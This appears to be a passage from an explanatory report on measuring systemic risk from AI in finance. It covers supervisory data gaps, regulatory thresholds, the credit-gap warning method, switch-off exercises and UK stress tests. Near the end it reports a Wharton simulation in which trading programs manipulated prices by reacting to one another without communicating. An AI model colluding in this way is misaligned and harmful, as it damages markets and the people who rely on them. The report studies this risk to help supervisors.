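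Proxies can also move differently from adoption. The FSB charts AI's share of patent applications by the largest American banks. That share grew for most of a decade, then leveled off over the last three years, as ChatGPT and its rivals spread through offices. A supervisor with a threshold for patents would have seen no growth in those years, perhaps because banks don't patent tools they buy.

The list for supplier dependence is the most useful. The FSB notes that a critical service, a concentrated market and a lack of substitutes don't necessarily create systemic risk individually, but together they can when a service fails. One proposed indicator is the share of the sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations depend on AI from outside suppliers. This measures reliance much more closely than the share of firms that use any AI. Combining it with each supplier's market share and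 the time needed to replace that supplier would allow at least a rough estimate of $L$.

### What supervisors actually collect

Few supervisors could make that estimate today. In early 2025, the FSB received 28 responses to a member survey from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, mostly by surveying firms, but their definitions of AI differed and a few had none. Over a third of the supervisors had formal AI reporting. Most reporting schemes were voluntary, so the firms most interested in AI may be more likely to take part. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data every year, and none more often.

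Data on the dangers were scarcer. Only a few authorities asked how critical an AI application was, usually relying on the firm's own judgment, and the FSB found little sign that any were studying substitutability in depth. AI suppliers are often outside financial supervisors' reach, so they have to ask the banks, which may know little about a supplier's own suppliers. The FSB couldn't yet identify specific indicators for misaligned AI systems, meaning those whose aims or outputs depart from what their developers or users intended.

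Even a simple count can be unreliable if firms classify the same thing differently. Some firms count a model they bought and then modified as third-party, while others count it as their own. Suppose a bank built four of its ten AI applications, bought three, and bought and modified the other three. Its share of third-party applications is 30% or 60%, depending on how it classifies the last group. If a regulator set a limit of 50%, the bank could be above or below it without changing its technology.

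The authorities in the survey suggested steps such as asking fewer questions and sharing data between regulators. One authority said its voluntary survey had a very high response rate because the questions were simple. The FSB promised to work toward common definitions and indicators.

The FSB's main follow-up in 2026 concerned how firms manage their own AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes 12 draft practices from June, covering the role of boards and senior managers and the stages of developing and using a model. The FSB published the final version in October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). Good governance at each bank should reduce the number of failures, but a bank's board can't see how many other banks depend on the same supplier.

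### Round numbers and evidence

The four numbers in EU law are $10^{25}$ operations, 10,000 business users, 10% of the population and 10% of a category of financial firms. All four are powers of ten and none has a margin of error, so they are very unlikely to have been estimated from data on failures.

All four thresholds are therefore administrative cut-offs, but some are better justified than others. DORA's percentages are the most closely tied to failure, because they count firms that would lose a critical function. The compute threshold has some support from the correlation between compute and capability. The 45 million threshold measures a potential audience reasonably well. The threshold of 10,000 business users is the least justified, because it ignores how large the users are, what they do with the model and whether they use it at all.

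An administrative cut-off can still be a good rule. A regulator with 50 inspectors can't examine every model or supplier, and companies need to know in advance whether a duty applies to them. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on these grounds, as a way to decide which models to examine more closely. But it would be a mistake to cite the cut-off as evidence of danger, or to assume that a supplier used by 9% of banks is safe.

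Supervisors could eventually use data collected under DORA to improve its threshold. DORA requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, and its registers show which suppliers those firms use. By matching the two, supervisors could check whether failures at widely used suppliers disrupt more financial services, and by how much. But large suppliers don't fail often, and supervisors would need many failures to estimate a threshold this way.

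## How would we know that an adoption figure gives warning of a crisis?

Banking crises are rare too, but economists have records of dozens of them and have used them to test possible warning signs. One of the best tested is the credit gap, which measures how far borrowing, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its long-run trend. An AI adoption figure would have to pass the same kind of test before a supervisor could treat it as a warning. Nobody can run that test yet, because there is no agreed list of AI failures that stopped a whole sector from working.

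### How the credit gap works

Let $x_t$ be the debts of households and non-financial companies in quarter $t$, as a percentage of a year's GDP, and let $\tau_t$ be the trend. The credit gap is $x_t-\tau_t$. If debts are 160% of GDP and the trend is 148%, the gap is 12 points. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) find the trend by choosing the line that minimizes

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}(x_s-\tau_s)^2+\lambda\sum_{s=2}^{t-1}\big[(\tau_{s+1}-\tau_s)-(\tau_s-\tau_{s-1})\big]^2$$

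The first sum keeps the trend close to the data, and the second penalizes changes in its slope. The BIS sets $\lambda$ at 400,000, which makes the trend so smooth that a few years of heavy lending barely move it. Each quarter's trend uses only data up to that quarter, because a supervisor at the time wouldn't have had later data.

### Missed crises and false alarms

The gap gives a warning whenever it is above a chosen threshold. For each possible threshold, researchers calculate the share of crises that followed a warning within a set period, usually three years, and the share of quiet periods that had a false alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed crises. Plotting the two shares against each other gives the signal curve. The area under it is the AUC, the measure that Wong and colleagues used for the sepsis model.

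The curve doesn't show which threshold to pick. In this invented example, a crisis follows within three years of 10% of all dates.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 80% | 70% |
| Quiet periods with a false alarm | 20% | 10% |
| Warnings that a crisis follows | 31% | 44% |

The low threshold is better only if a missed crisis does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. BIS researchers usually consider only thresholds that predict at least two thirds of crises, then choose the one with the fewest false alarms. Under that rule they would choose the high threshold here, though more than half of its warnings would still be false.

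*Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (Borio and Lowe, 2002) tested the credit-to-GDP gap on 38 crises in 34 countries between 1960 and 1999. A threshold of about 4 percentage points caught nearly four fifths of the crises, with false alarms in a little under a fifth of other years. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) compared the gap with measures such as property prices and bank profits, using more than 40 crises in 36 countries, and found that the gap was the best guide to when banks should build up capital. International banking rules already used the gap by then. Under guidance from 2010, the extra capital required of banks starts to rise when the gap passes 2 points and reaches its usual maximum when the gap is 10 points, though supervisors can use their judgment.

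### Criticisms of the credit gap

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that later data changed the estimated trend so much that revisions to the US credit gap were as large as the gap itself. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) replied that the gap had predicted crises in tests that already used the unrevised trend. This is a good defense of the gap as a warning sign, but not as a measure of how far credit is from its normal level.

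Hamilton (2018) argued that the method for finding the trend can create patterns that aren't in the data. Drehmann and Yetman (2018) largely accepted this, then compared several kinds of gap in 42 countries and found none that predicted crises better. Repullo and Saurina (2011) also objected that the gap can stay high after growth has slowed, so banks might have to raise capital in a slump. The BIS economists answered that the extra capital is meant to protect banks, not to smooth the economy, and that supervisors should use other signals to decide when to release it.

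The evidence is also weaker than the number of crises suggests, because many happened together around 2008. The gap measures domestic borrowing, so it gave no warning of the heavy losses German banks took on American mortgages. An AI adoption rate has a similar weakness if it leaves out a sector's suppliers.

### Sixteen sector-years without a crisis

AI has no comparable list of crises. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, wrote for the Bank of England in April that financial firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. Without crises, researchers can't calculate what share of them a given threshold would have predicted. Every alarm so far would have been false, so a threshold of 99% adoption would look better than one of 20% simply because it would have set off hardly any alarms, even if it could not warn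 of a crisis.

A quiet record is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a supervisor watches finance, healthcare, government and defense for four years, or 16 sector-years, and sees no AI crisis. If each sector has the same yearly crisis probability $p$ and all the sector-years are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{16}$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies

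$$(1-p)^{16}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/16}\approx 17\%$$

At 17% a year, each sector would have a crisis about every six years on average. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 sector-years without a crisis, or almost 75 years of watching four sectors.

Even that limit rests on the generous assumption that the sectors fail independently. If all four rent computing from the same few companies and would fail together, the four years provide only four observations, and the limit rises to 53%. Comparing high and low adoption is harder still. With eight sector-years without a crisis on each side of a proposed threshold, the yearly probability of a crisis could be as high as 31% on either side, so crossing the threshold might multiply the risk, reduce it or make no difference.

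The record of AI adoption is also too short and inconsistent for a test like the one for credit. The BIS had decades of credit data, whereas the Census Bureau changed its main AI question twice in the year to October 2026.

### Counting smaller failures instead

Researchers could test whether adoption predicts smaller failures, which are more common than crises, but records of these failures depend on who reports what. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor based on news stories. One entry, OECD's *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026), covers the Bank's efforts to prevent trouble, and according to its summary, no harm has occurred. If researchers counted every entry as a failure, careful supervision would make a sector look more dangerous.

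News coverage probably also grows with adoption. Suppose a sector doubles its AI use, the failure rate per use stays the same, and journalists who used to report 20% of failures now report 40%. Reported failures would quadruple. A researcher would see a strong relationship between adoption and reported failures per use, but only because journalists covered a larger share of failures.

Mandatory reports to regulators are more consistent, but the reporting rules change. More than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved an outside party, such as a technology supplier, according to SC Magazine UK. That share covers attacks on all kinds of technology, so it doesn't measure how often AI fails. New reporting rules take effect on March 18, 2027, and any jump in incidents after that date could come from the rules.

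Supplier outages are easier to date and harder to hide. On October 20, 2026, a power failure at a Google Cloud data center in London disrupted withdrawals, transfers and card top-ups at the digital bank Revolut, as Digital Journal's *Power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupting UK banks* (2026) reports. The outage also affected Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland and HSBC, according to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026). This wasn't an AI failure, but the same power failure could have taken down an AI system running in that building. If banks recorded how many payments each outage stopped, researchers could check whether outages stop more payments at banks that rely more on AI. They would need to compare banks with similar backups, or they might mistake poor planning for an effect of AI.

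Near misses could be even more useful, because there are more of them. For instance, a bank might catch a credit model's error an hour before it reached customers. But a careful bank finds and records more near misses than a careless one, so a low count can be a sign of carelessness.

### What happens once a number triggers duties

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The label "high-impact" brought US agencies extra work, which gave them an incentive to interpret it narrowly, and many did. A bank could likewise avoid duties that began once AI made 50% of its lending decisions without review. It could pay one employee to click "approve" on every decision, and the reported share would fall to zero with no change in how the bank lends.

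Some measures are harder to manipulate than others. A bank can quickly reclassify a chatbot, but it can't easily fake the time stamps of payments processed during an unannounced test. Supervisors could also collect some figures only for research, which would give firms less reason to distort them.

If supervisors act on a warning and prevent a crisis, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. This has also been a problem for the credit gap since it entered the banking rules, and it would be a problem for an AI threshold from the start.

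### Switching a supplier off on purpose

A supervisor doesn't have to wait for a failure to learn what one would do. In a switch-off exercise, a bank would disconnect an AI system at an agreed time and record how long staff took to notice, how much work they got through by hand, how many mistakes they made, and how long it took to get a replacement working. Let $T_h$ be the time the service can hold out without the AI and $T_s$ the time needed to switch. The service breaks down if

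$$T_s>T_h$$

This comparison has a threshold that doesn't depend on a list of past crises: whether replacing a system would take longer than the institution can manage without it. If a hospital can work by hand for two days but needs three weeks to install another system, it has a problem whether national adoption is 10% or 90%.

British financial firms already have something close to $T_h$. They must set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption that an important service can bear. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the FCA welcomed firms' growing use of transaction volumes and values, as well as time, to set these tolerances. Volumes and values help because a bank that processes 60% of its payments by hand can last longer than one that processes 5%.

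Exercises also produce evidence faster than waiting does. If 20 randomly chosen banks switched off the same supplier and all of them coped, supervisors could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of all banks would fail to cope. That is a tighter limit than 16 quiet sector-years give, but it applies only to what would happen to banks if the supplier failed. The exercise doesn't measure how likely that failure is.

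Testing banks one at a time can still give a misleadingly good result, because the backup supplier has only one new customer to serve. The FCA found this problem in an exercise with about 120 leaders from finance, government and defense, which simulated damaged subsea cables and false satellite signals. According to the FCA's *Defence, Security, and Resilience Lab*, several firms may rely on the same cable route or software supplier without realizing it. It suggests that firms test whether their backups would still work if others using them were in trouble too. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said on December 1 that many of the plans firms had made alone failed once the simulated attack began, YAC News reports.

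Executives can expose a bad plan by discussing it, but discussion can't prove that a plan works. Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, writes that the British bank Monzo has built a completely separate backup bank for this kind of outage. Moving real customers onto it for a while is the way to find out how well it works.

Supervisors could test for correlated errors without switching anything off, by sending the same 10,000 invented loan applications to every lender and seeing which ones they all misjudge.

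### What Britain has done so far

The House of Commons Treasury Committee found that neither the Bank of England nor the FCA ran cyber or market stress tests designed for AI, and said both must start doing so, according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, denied that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. In its reply, the Bank agreed that stress tests are valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. Instead, it promised to include AI in existing cyber and operational tests, and described joint work with other countries to simulate when AI traders would herd.

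| Exercise | Subject | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience stress test | Disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers | During 2026, findings in summer 2027 |
| Industry-wide simulation | Disruption at a global cloud provider | October 2026 |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Coordination during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI | December 2026 |
| Next operational resilience stress test | Includes a frontier AI scenario | 2027 |

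The first row comes from the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* and the rest from Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The cloud exercises come closest to switching off an AI supplier, since many banks reach their models through cloud companies. The frontier AI scenarios seem to be mostly about cyberattacks. That fits firms' worries, as 88% of those that responded to the regulators expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. None of the four seems to require banks to turn off their own AI.

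Participation in the Bank's stress test is voluntary. In the 2024 round, firms modeled the effects of a hypothetical disruption, so their answers could be only as accurate as their knowledge of their own systems. The tests can still change policy. After the 2022 round, which simulated corrupted data in a retail payment system, the Bank revised how much disruption to payments it will tolerate.

The Bank has also planned for AI shocks from outside the banks. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reports that the Bank would war-game widespread job losses and business failures, and consider adding the resulting loan defaults to its main bank stress tests. A bank that uses no AI could fail such a test if its borrowers lost their jobs.

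The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that it added a second group on November 17, made up of BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. None of the nine mainly builds AI models, though Google and Microsoft sell them. Breeden said an AI provider could be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability.

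### Grading the candidates

We can't grade any measure on how well it predicts AI crises, because there hasn't been one. The grades below instead reflect how directly each measure relates to the damage a failure would cause.

| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Where AI use might spread | Ignores whether anyone uses AI | Very weak |
| Adoption rate | The most that a failure could hit directly, if counted by activity | Counts light and heavy users alike | Weak |
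| Spending | Rapid growth in paid use | Falling prices and bundled software hide use | Weak |
| Tokens | How much text AI processes | Ignores how much depends on it | Weak |
| Provider concentration | How many users one failure could reach | Different suppliers may share a model or cloud | Fair |
| Share of unsupervised decisions | How far an error could travel before a person sees it | Reviewers may approve everything | Fair |
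| Time to switch | Whether a service would outlast an outage | Untested estimates may be too hopeful | Good, if tested |

A supervisor can still use the four weak measures to decide where to look. If a hospital group's token use rises tenfold in a year, the supervisor has reason to ask what the tokens are for.

Provider concentration and time to switch are more useful together than apart. A supplier with 80% of a market is a minor worry if every customer can replace it in an hour, and a slow switch at one small bank mostly affects that bank. The loss from a failure is the product of reliance, supplier share and missing fallbacks, and the two measures together cover most of this.

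The share of decisions that AI makes unsupervised relates to a different danger, that AI makes mistakes while running normally. In trading, this share still seems low. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. It also describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs ended up manipulating prices without communicating, by reacting to each other's moves. A person who approves each trade at one bank might not notice such manipulation.

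A bank could test whether its reviewers really supervise loan decisions by slipping 100 bad recommendations into a month of loan files and counting how many they stop. If they stop 95, the bank can fairly call those decisions supervised, but if they stop only 10, it should report most of them as unsupervised, even if a person approved each one.
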